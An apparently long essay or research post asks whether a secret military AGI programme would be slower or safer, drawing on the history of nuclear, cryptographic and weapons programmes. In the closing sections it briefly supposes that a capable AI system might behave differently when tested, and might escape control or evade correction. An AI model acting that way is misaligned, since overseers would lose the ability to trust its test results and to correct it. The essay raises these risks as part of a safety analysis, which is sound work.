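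If Hymans is right, a secret AI programme's speed would depend more on who made its technical decisions than on how well it kept secrets. An American programme could be fast if it left those decisions to experienced researchers, but a leader who demanded results by a certain date and replaced staff who disagreed might slow it considerably.

### A discovery that GCHQ did not use

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone outside the agency. The technique lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. A recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a different key that decrypts it. Most experts had assumed this was impossible.

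James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he had no practical method. His colleagues looked for one for more than three years. In late 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Malcolm Williamson, another new recruit, devised a different one soon afterwards. GCHQ told the NSA about the work, but public-key encryption needed more computing power than was practical at the time, and neither agency turned it into a widely used product in that decade.

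Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers who knew nothing of this, published the idea in November 1976. By the following spring Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found essentially the same method as Cocks. Businesses later used it to protect payments and other messages on the internet. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own discovery until 1997.

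The open community went from published idea to working method in about half a year, while GCHQ took nearly four years. The chain-of-breakthroughs model predicts such a gap, since many more people could work on the problem once they knew about it. But GCHQ still found the method first. IBM and the NSA also knew before academics did about the attack they designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist. A small closed group with unusual talent and a strong reason to study a problem can stay ahead of an open field for years.

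Secrecy delayed the use of public-key cryptography more than it delayed its discovery. An intelligence agency in the 1970s had no online commerce to protect, and the companies that would have wanted the method did not know it existed. Armies, by contrast, can already think of many uses for AI, so a military programme that discovered a more powerful training method would probably try to use it.

### Budgets, rules and reviews

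Evidence that defence bureaucracy slows development is easier to find. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average expected time from the start of a major programme to its first delivery at just over 12 years. Delivery usually means that some military units have a basic version and can operate it. At that pace, a programme that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, would make its first delivery in 2031.

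The 43 major programmes that have delivered took 132 months on average, and 17 that have not yet delivered are expected to take 149. GAO left out another six that have no new delivery date, most of them because of long delays. It expects the average to rise.

These weapons include submarines and aircraft, which take years to manufacture, so the average overstates how long software should take. But military software can be slow too. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new ground control system for GPS satellites after the service had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not acting on user feedback, and a list of unsolved problems was growing.

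The Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule before designing it, whereas AI companies train a model, see what it can do and then change their plans. Under the Pentagon's approach, an AI programme might spend years building a system to specifications that were out of date before training began. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes, intended to last no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on several technologies that were not yet ready.

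Engineers spend little of this delay checking whether a weapon is safe. GAO attributes delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. Tests cause some delay by exposing faults, but a late programme is also under pressure to shorten its remaining tests. GAO found that delays had left less time for the milestones before delivery.

The figures also exclude classified programmes, which take a substantial share of military spending. Because the figures describe how the Pentagon buys weapons through unclassified programmes, they are weak evidence about a secret AI programme.

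### How crash programmes escaped the rules

The best-known secret American projects were much faster than the weapons in GAO's sample. American officials were planning serious work on an atomic bomb in late 1941, and the attack on Pearl Harbor made it more urgent, according to a history from the Nuclear Museum. The Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942, and the first bomb was tested about three years later, on 16 July 1945. By the end of that year, the project had cost about $2 billion, or well over $30 billion in today's money.

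Groves had powers that few programme managers have in peacetime. Wartime law let the Army award contracts without competitive bidding, and the project could claim scarce materials ahead of other users. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Groves also funded several methods of making bomb material at once, and began building factories before scientists had solved basic problems with the production processes. Ordinary procurement rules discourage this because some of the factories might prove useless.

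President Eisenhower approved Corona, the first successful American spy satellite programme, in February 1958. The first capsule of film came back from orbit two and a half years later, in August 1960, after a dozen missions had returned nothing. Historians commonly put the cost of the whole programme, which ran until 1972, at about $850 million. A small group led by Richard Bissell of the CIA ran it with the Air Force. The CIA could spend money on its director's word, without the usual public accounting, and could hire contractors in secret. The government told the public that the launches were scientific flights.

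In both projects, secrecy helped the managers avoid procedures that would have slowed them. Corona's managers could keep launching after a long run of failures partly because few people knew what the rockets were for. Bureaucracy may therefore slow a secret military programme less than people hope.

Famous successes are a biased sample, though. The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft was also highly classified, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 after spending about $5 billion without receiving a single aircraft. Emergency powers and money help only if the engineers can solve the technical problems. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make one nuclear bomb within months from reactor fuel it already had, but Hymans reports that it made almost no progress.

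In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz offered an explanation for the mixed record. He thought secrecy could work well in an emergency because the people who join a new project bring the habits of open science. Over time, he argued, officials who face no outside criticism begin to settle technical disputes by political strength, and the organisation declines. He gave few examples, and agencies such as the NSA have done secret technical work for decades without any obvious decline. If he was right, a secret AI programme would be fastest in its first few years, which might be the years that matter most if AGI is close.

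### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In a passage headed "Speed Wins", the Department of War (2026) tells its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memorandum does not define alignment, and the passage is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, so Hegseth may have meant ordinary unreliability more than an AGI that escapes control. Nearly all of the strategy concerns models that companies have built, and it announces no project to build AGI, although it has a classified annex. It is therefore evidence of the attitudes of a likely owner of a secret programme, but does not show that such a programme exists.

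The department's instructions fit the slogan. It wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Staff must remove "blockers" that delay experiments and deployment, and the department lists testing and certification as possible blockers. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Staff must weigh risks "as if we were at war", and seven leading projects must each give a first demonstration within six months. The U.S. Navy's data and AI strategy similarly aims to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level".

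The Pentagon treats its own slowness as a fault in this memorandum, which is evidence against expecting it to slow AI down out of caution. It may still fail to speed up. In July, six months after Hegseth signed the strategy, GAO reported that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up weapons buying. An order to hurry could remove only the tests and leave the slow contracts in place, because the board can waive the department's own testing rules more easily than it can speed up a supplier.

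### When progress depends on chips

Developers make AI models more capable by using more computing power as well as through a chain of breakthroughs, and a secret programme can buy more chips without help from outside colleagues. Earlier weapons also depended partly on computing. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which discusses Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, points out that computing was a major bottleneck for that project.

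Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's computing power grows fourfold each year and better methods triple what each chip can do. Its effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year and reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 2.8 years. If isolation halves a secret programme's yearly gain from better methods to 1.5 times, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year and reaches the same level after about 3.9 years, only about 13 months later. A state could eliminate that delay by increasing the programme's computing power eightfold a year instead of fourfold.

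Paying for that growth might be harder than keeping up with the science. The Department of War plans to take advantage of the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. Those investors expect to earn the money back from customers. If a ban closed the companies, a secret programme would have few customers, and Congress would have to replace the lost investment. The Manhattan Project cost a small fraction of that sum in today's money, and Congress has refused far less for the Energy Department's proposed AI office. A government could give the programme a fast start by seizing existing chips and data centres, but it would still have to pay for the next generation.

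A shortage of money could therefore slow a state programme more than isolation does, but only if the programme replaced the companies. If investors kept paying for commercial data centres, the military could rent or requisition space in them.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI, which could weaken the isolation argument further. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate needs an independent check because Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work.

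OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But according to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

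An outside test produced less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the test suggests that writing the code for an experiment is easier to automate than judging what the experiment means.

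None of these measurements shows how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest one step at a time at their old speed, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be smaller, because people must check the AI's work, or larger, because AI may also speed up the work people lead.

If AI research becomes more automated, a secret programme would need fewer outside colleagues. Ten cleared researchers with enough chips could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, and the copies could share every result without publishing anything. In the model of closed cells, the group of ten would then count as a much larger one. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would replace a research community's labour better than its variety of opinion.

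Automation would also change which bureaucratic delays matter. A programme would have less need to recruit people and wait months for their security clearances, and would depend more on chips, electricity and access to the best existing model. It could begin close to the frontier if it obtained a leading company's model, but would begin years behind if it had to train its own from scratch. The research so far suggests that isolation would still slow a secret programme to some extent, because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. That effect will probably shrink as AI systems take over those tasks.

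### Would a delay help alignment?

A slower programme gives people more time to solve alignment only if secrecy delays alignment research by less than it delays AGI. Suppose companies would reach AGI in 10 years and researchers would need 12 years to learn how to align it, so AGI would arrive two years too early. If secrecy makes both jobs take 50% longer, AGI arrives after 15 years and the solution after 18, so the gap grows to three years. If secrecy adds 50% to the time needed for AGI but only 20% to the time needed for alignment, the solution arrives about seven months before AGI. If it adds 20% for AGI and 50% for alignment, AGI arrives six years too early.

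How secrecy would affect alignment research depends partly on what kind of research alignment needs. Some people who would welcome secret AI development want to look for a technology that is easier to align than today's neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data in ways their makers do not fully understand. That search needs little help from the leading laboratories, so it could continue in the open while secrecy slowed other AI development. Most current alignment research, however, studies existing models. Outsiders can do some of it on models that anyone may download, but they need access to the most advanced systems to find problems that appear only in those systems.

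The secret programme could still read whatever outside researchers published. Its own safety staff would face the same clearance and compartment rules as everyone else, and would perhaps need access to more compartments, because they need to see how the whole system works. An engineer can often make one component faster without seeing the rest. Strict compartmentalisation could therefore slow alignment research more than capabilities research.

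A delay also helps safety research more if it comes late in development. While a programme waits a year for a contract before training begins, safety researchers can study only older and weaker models. If it instead held back a nearly finished AGI for a year, they could test the system they actually need to align. Procurement rules mostly cause early delays. For a late one, the programme's owner would have to stop when the system was almost ready, and under the January memorandum staff must put speed ahead of alignment at that point.

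Either kind of delay matters only if the secret programme replaces the companies, since otherwise they would reach AGI at their own pace.

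## Have secret military programmes been careful with dangerous technology?

A secret programme might make AI safer even without slowing it down, if the people running it were careful. Armed forces have managed nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons under classification for decades, some of them very well. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has the best record.

### How Rickover ran the Navy's reactors

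Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, founded Naval Reactors in 1948 to put nuclear reactors into warships, and directed it for almost 34 years. NASA (2003) studied the organisation to help make its own crewed spacecraft safer. By then the Navy had run reactors in 210 ships for a combined 5,400-plus years, and it reported no reactor accidents.

Rickover personally chose every member of his headquarters staff and every officer who entered the programme, and his successors did the same. According to *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the then director's 2003 testimony to Congress, new headquarters engineers spent two weeks at a working reactor, six months on a graduate-level course and three weeks in a shipyard. Many stayed for their whole careers, and senior managers averaged more than 25 years in the programme. An engineer who designed a component might therefore still be responsible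 for it years later, when crews were relying on it. U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* treats this care over selection and training as the programme's distinguishing feature.

Rickover also separated technical authority from command. A submarine's captain commands the crew that runs the reactor but cannot change its safety rules. Naval Reactors sets those rules, trains the operators, audits the ships and controls the design. Its director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, serves for eight years and has the rank of a four-star admiral, so few officers can pressure him. Every technical manager whose area is affected by a critical decision must agree to it, so a project manager who is worried about a deadline cannot make one alone. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses.

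The director hears about small faults quickly. Captains write to him every three months when their ships are operating, and the heads of field offices write every two weeks. When someone reports a minor problem, the staff ask which other ships might have it, what the worst outcome could be and who disagrees with the proposed repair. The director receives dissenters' arguments before he decides. The staff also study other organisations' disasters. By May 2003, one of the programme's laboratories had held 143 sessions of its seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

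The Navy's reactors could have a perfect record and still carry some risk. If the true rate had been one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about a 5% chance of completing 5,400 reactor-years without one. At that rate, the 103 reactors it had in 2003 would have an accident about every 17 years on average. The record makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it alone cannot show that the risk is as low as people would want for an AGI.

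Much of this description also comes from the Navy. Bowman was describing his own organisation, and a Naval Reactors official helped write and check NASA's account of it. NASA once described itself just as reassuringly. Its officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of another shuttle in 2003, that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the board concluded that this did not reflect reality. The Navy's claim is easier to believe because a serious release of radiation would be hard to hide. The Navy's nuclear ships had visited more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, where host governments could test the water.

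Naval Reactors also publishes regular reports on radiation exposure, the environment and workplace safety, including its *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026), although most of its technical requirements are classified. Civilian nuclear regulators have reviewed its reactor designs but do not license them. The Navy therefore mostly keeps its methods secret while publishing its safety record. This is easier for reactors than for AI, because a worker's radiation dose, unlike a model's failed test, reveals little about what the technology can do.

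### SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher

The Navy was less careful with the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, then the Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy's best guess, given in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), is that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water caused short circuits, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then seems to have blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks, which should have brought the boat to the surface.

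The Navy had received a warning about the pipe joints. During the Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, as many as they could test without delaying the ship. About 14% were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy does not count the loss as a reactor accident because the reactor did not leak or melt, but its shutdown left the crew without power when they needed it most.

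Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification scheme meant to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if water gets in. It covers the design, materials, construction and testing of every part that matters for either aim. Workers must sign a record of each job, and inspectors must review it. The Navy will not certify a part if the record is missing, however well the part is made.

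Three separate offices share control. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, but only the technical authority can approve departures from the standards, and a safety office audits everyone. An official certifies each submarine for sea trials after hearing any objections, and the Navy reviews it again after the trials. Shipyard workers and managers attend annual training, where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

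The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, but has never lost one certified under SUBSAFE. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats, so the rate after the Second World War is a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines between the end of the war and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026, but it has lost only one, the uncertified Scorpion, in 1968. Much of the improvement is probably due to SUBSAFE, and some to better designs and a smaller fleet.

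The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence suggested SUBSAFE would not have saved the submarine. His conclusion is uncertain because the U.S. Navy says the cause of the sinking is unknown.

SUBSAFE itself has had lapses. Audits in the mid-1980s found faults in certified parts, and a senior review group concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had just made the safety office independent, which helped the office find the problem. But from 1985 to 2017, the Navy's checks failed to catch the director of metallurgy at a supplier's foundry in Washington state, who was falsifying tests on steel for Navy submarines.

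### Why the Soviet fleet had more accidents

The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had a far worse record. NKS (1996), a Nordic nuclear safety research body, lists accidents on the submarine K-8 in 1960 and on a Hotel-class submarine in July 1961. The Hotel-class submarine was the K-19, which had no backup system for cooling its reactor. When a coolant pipe failed, sailors entered the reactor compartment to build a backup cooling system, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

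In 1968 a reactor accident on another submarine, the K-27, killed nine people and injured 83, according to the Johnston's Archive *Database of radiological incidents and related events*. In August 1985 workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, had just refuelled the K-431 when they noticed that a reactor lid was leaking. When they raised the lid again, the reactor exploded, killing ten men, according to Johnston's *K-431 submarine reactor accident, 1985*. The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* reports that ten Soviet submarines had nuclear accidents and an eleventh had an accident during refuelling.

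Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the Americans' better record. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States did, and most of them had two reactors. If Soviet reactors ran for twice as many years in total as American ones, and the two fleets were equally safe, the chance that ten accidents would all happen in the Soviet fleet would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

Secrecy cannot explain the difference, because both fleets were secret. Engineering explains part of it. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* credits the American record to standard designs, good maintenance and training, and reports that accidents damaged five early Soviet reactors beyond repair. The Soviet navy tried several kinds of reactor, including one cooled by liquid metal. It was also trying to catch up, having begun building its first nuclear submarine in 1955, after the Americans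 had launched theirs. The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017) argues that the submarine's designers gave up safety for performance.

Military discipline alone does not explain the American success, because the US Army had a fatal reactor accident in January 1961. An operator at its SL-1 reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod out too far by hand, causing an explosion that killed him and two colleagues. The Army later gave up its reactor programme. Rickover worked for the same government during the same arms race, so his organisation probably made much of the difference.

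Rickover also had support in Congress, which admired him and kept him in his job for decades, partly because he testified often and in detail. He could therefore refuse a risky plan without ending his career. A Soviet engineer who objected had no independent legislature or newspaper to turn to. The Soviet navy also hid accidents from many of its own specialists, which made repeats more likely.

A secret AI programme could copy many of Rickover's rules. Congress could create a technically trained safety director with a long term in office, authority over every laboratory and the power to stop a training run. It would be harder to find another Rickover or to wait 25 years for experience to accumulate.

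### How safe a nuclear weapon must be

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of military caution, because they must be ready to explode on command but must not explode at any other time. Crawford (2023), who writes a newsletter about the history of technology, explains that crews at first kept a bomb's nuclear core in a vault, separate from the rest of the bomb. Later designs sealed the core inside the bomb, which made the weapons quicker to use but meant that engineers had to build the safeguards into the bomb itself.

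In a typical nuclear weapon, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core. To produce a nuclear explosion, the shell must detonate almost evenly on all sides and crush the core. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the explosive at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation starting at any single point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The weapon's design must ensure this without a removable safety device.

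Permissive action links are locks that guard against deliberate misuse by preventing a crew or a thief from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe.

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote numerical limits for accidental detonation. Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia, the national laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety systems of American warheads, describes these Walske criteria as a response to early accidents. They appear in House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990):

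| Situation, before anyone signals the weapon to arm | Highest permitted chance of accidental nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| A fire, crash or other abnormal event | 1 in a million for each warhead in each event |

With about 30,000 weapons, the first limit allows roughly a 1 in 33,000 chance that one of them will detonate in normal conditions during its lifetime. The second allows a larger risk for each warhead in an accident, so the total risk depends on how often accidents happen. Officials had earlier considered a much looser standard. According to Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, one early report treated it as acceptable for accidental detonations to kill as many Americans each year as natural disasters did.

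In 1972, Sandia's engineers found a way to meet the new limits by isolating the parts that fire the weapon behind two switches called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters the right code, and the other only when the weapon senses motion that matches its intended flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in less than one in a thousand accidents, which gives one in a million for both if the failures are independent. But if the heat or shock that makes the first link fail also makes the second fail in 1% of cases, the chance of both failing rises to one in 100,000. Sandia therefore added a weak link, a component that breaks early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

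### Faults that waited for years

The armed forces were slow to install this equipment. Engineers could have made older weapons safer in 1973, but the government did not begin modifying them until 1984. A task group appointed by the president called the delay distressing.

| What needed doing | Engineers were ready or had warned | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Put the new safety system in a new weapon | 1972 | 1977 |
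| Start modifying existing weapons | 1973 | 1984 |
| Take SRAM-A missiles off bombers on alert | 1974 | 1990 |

The SRAM-A was a nuclear missile that B-52 bombers carried while they waited on runways, ready to take off within minutes. It lacked the new safety system, and Sandia's engineers and others worried that an aircraft fire might scatter its plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 an engine of a B-52 loaded with these missiles burned for about three hours at Grand Forks in North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The missiles stayed on alert for almost ten more years, until the defence secretary withdrew them in June 1990, shortly after a newspaper made the danger public.

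That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of the arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, and the other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. They had security clearances but did not work for the programmes they reviewed.

They praised how carefully the services guarded deployed weapons and found that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But only about half of the stockpile had Sandia's modern safety system, and only a quarter had a newer explosive that is much less likely to detonate in a crash. The older explosive could detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the newer one would need an impact of at least 1,200.

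The panel also found that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than the designers had believed. The designers did not know about this risk until new supercomputers revealed it by simulating an accidental detonation in three dimensions instead of two.

Officials sometimes rejected an option they knew was safer. In 1983 they chose the more sensitive of two explosives for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, and placed the warheads around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The safer explosive was heavier, so using it would have required smaller warheads, seven warheads per missile instead of eight, or about a tenth less range. Officials judged the safety gain too small to justify any of these changes. The Navy kept the design, and when the Energy Department refurbished the W88 decades later, it again used the more sensitive type of explosive.

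This decision may have been defensible, since the Navy moves these missiles rarely and under heavy guard. It still shows how a military owner is likely to treat safety when greater safety would reduce performance. The Pentagon's written policy was to seek the greatest safety "consistent with operational requirements". An AI programme under the same policy might reject a model its staff understood well in favour of a less predictable one that performed better.

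Drell's panel blamed the way the government organised safety reviews. The armed service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed it, so officers could damage their careers by objecting. The top nuclear weapons post at the Energy Department had also lacked a permanent holder for more than three years. The panel recommended a "red team" for every weapon, drawn from outside its design team, that could take unresolved disputes directly to the two responsible cabinet secretaries. It also wanted to require designers to show that a weapon was safe, so that nobody could approve it merely because no one had shown it to be dangerous.

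Outside scrutiny therefore worked despite classification, but only after a delay. Two earlier reviews had complained about the slow pace. It took a congressional committee that could withhold funding, and a public disclosure, to get some of the faults corrected.

### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used America's nuclear forces to test two theories of accidents. One was high-reliability theory, developed by Berkeley researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work every day with few disasters. It holds that an organisation can run hazardous technology very safely if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for people and equipment, trains constantly and learns from mistakes. Naval Reactors is close to this ideal.

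The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means each fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. Backups may not help, because they add complexity and can fail for the same reason as the parts they protect.

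Sagan found many near-accidents in the archives on nuclear weapons, including some that safety measures had caused. He had reasoned that the archives should contain both if Perrow was right even about nuclear weapons, where the record seemed to support the optimists. The commanders knew how terrible an accident would be, had plenty of money, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

One false alarm happened on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters got the signal that war had begun. They were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

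The next day, an Air Force base in California test-launched an unarmed long-range missile on schedule, although other missiles at the base by then carried nuclear warheads. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey wrongly reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had loaded a training tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

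As a precaution, the Air Force kept a B-52 in the air near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs. Their ordinary explosives detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice. If one bomb had caused a nuclear explosion, it could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked to commanders like the start of a Soviet attack.

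Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He added that organisations often learn the wrong lesson from a near-accident because the people responsible want to avoid blame. Two of the Berkeley researchers, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, replied that they had never claimed good organisations could prevent every accident, and that the two theories did not really compete.

A near-accident is evidence both that something went wrong and that something stopped it, and it matters a great deal what stopped it. At Thule the bombs' one-point safety held, which was a success for the engineers. At Volk Field an officer acted quickly, and at Grand Forks the wind was blowing the right way. Nuclear forces survived partly through good design and partly through luck, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

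The Navy's reactors probably did better than the Air Force's bombers because a reactor programme can usually wait while engineers look into a fault. A bomber force on alert must be ready to launch within minutes, so any added safeguard might lose it the war. A secret AI programme would resemble the reactors if its owner let it wait, but under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy it would be more like the bombers.

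### Where the comparison with AI fails

These programmes dealt with machines that their designers largely understood. Physicists knew how a chain reaction worked, and engineers could heat or crush a safety switch a thousand times and count the failures. Even so, the Drell panel warned that nobody could confirm a probability such as one in a million for every possible accident. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance that an AI system will evade correction, and military rules for testing autonomous weapons do not provide one.

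Unlike a warhead, a capable AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested. If it does, even an organisation as careful as Naval Reactors could collect a complete file of signed safety evidence for a dangerous system.

The Navy learned mainly from failures it could see. It set up SUBSAFE only after losing 16 submarines, and the fleet and the country survived each loss and could correct the mistake. If an AGI escaped control, its makers might not get another attempt. But weaker AI systems already fail in visible ways, and a programme that studied those failures as Rickover studied small faults could learn from them before it faced that risk.

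Submarine engineers also had a personal reason to be careful. Idaho National Laboratory, where the Navy tested its early reactors, notes that a submarine's crew had no way to escape an accident. Many designers and managers still go to sea on a new submarine's first trials. People working on a secret AGI would share the danger with everyone else, but the danger might seem too abstract to change how they worked.

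The historical record includes only what governments have released or failed to hide. *Broken Arrow Nuclear Weapon Accidents* lists mostly American accidents because Russia has been more secretive, so a simple count would make the more open country look more dangerous. The Drell panel kept its findings on particular weapons in a classified section. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps. A Sandia engineer wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public could not read his assessment until 2013.

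## What happens to mistakes when outsiders cannot see them?

Hiding a fault from the public need not make an accident more likely if the engineers who can repair it know about it, but secrecy rules often hide faults from some of those engineers too. Workers may not learn that their materials are dangerous, and experts elsewhere cannot check the programme's calculations. Other sites with the same equipment may not hear about earlier failures, and people living nearby may get no warning after an accident. All of this has happened in nuclear and biological programmes, although secrecy was rarely the only cause.

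### Oak Ridge and the green water

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was the Manhattan Project site that separated uranium-235, the explosive form, from ordinary uranium. Its production workers did not know what the uranium was for, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the early days of Los Alamos. General Groves wanted to keep them from knowing. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos in April 1943 over such secrecy rules, telling Oppenheimer that they meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

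The physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how the Army's secrecy rules nearly caused an accident. Staff at Oak Ridge kept making errors in measuring the uranium-235 in their samples, so Emilio Segrè, a senior Los Alamos physicist, insisted on visiting. The Army refused at first because it wanted to keep what Los Alamos knew in one place. When Segrè arrived, he saw workers wheeling along a tank of green uranium nitrate solution. They told him they would handle the purified uranium in the same way.

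The Army knew that too much uranium-235 in one place would start a chain reaction. But its officers were thinking of the amount needed for a bomb, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms. The plant would never hold that much in purified form. The officers did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. A chain reaction can sustain itself in less than a kilogram of uranium-235 dissolved in water, compared with roughly 50 kilograms for a bare ball of the metal. The reaction could give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

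Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely store, and Feynman took the results there. He found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. Engineers then redesigned the plant so that one stuck valve could not let a dangerous amount of uranium build up.

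Feynman told this story about thirty years later and may have embellished it. *Searching for a response* (2019), a historical paper on his wartime work, agrees that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to stop untrained technicians from accidentally assembling a critical mass, though it may rely partly on Feynman's own recollections. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces a 1943 memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between free discussion and Groves's need-to-know rule. The memo confirms that the rule existed, but Feynman is the only source for the conversation with the colonel.

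Briefing the plant's engineers removed the workers' ignorance, as publishing the physics would have, but without revealing anything to the public. The Oak Ridge case is therefore evidence against compartmentalisation more than against secrecy in general. Knowing about a hazard also doesn't always prevent an accident. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two Los Alamos physicists who understood chain reactions very well, died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. In 1958, a uranium solution at Oak Ridge went critical in a drum that workers thought they were filling with water, irradiating eight people, all of whom survived.

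Feynman also saw young technicians at Los Alamos work faster after they learned what their calculations were for. The Army had assigned them to run calculating machines without telling them why, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the bomb to them, they solved nine in the next three months. They also found a faster way to fix mistakes. A wrong number on one punched card affected only the cards near it at first, so they recalculated a batch of ten cards instead of all fifty. Feynman had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the work, which must explain some of the improvement.

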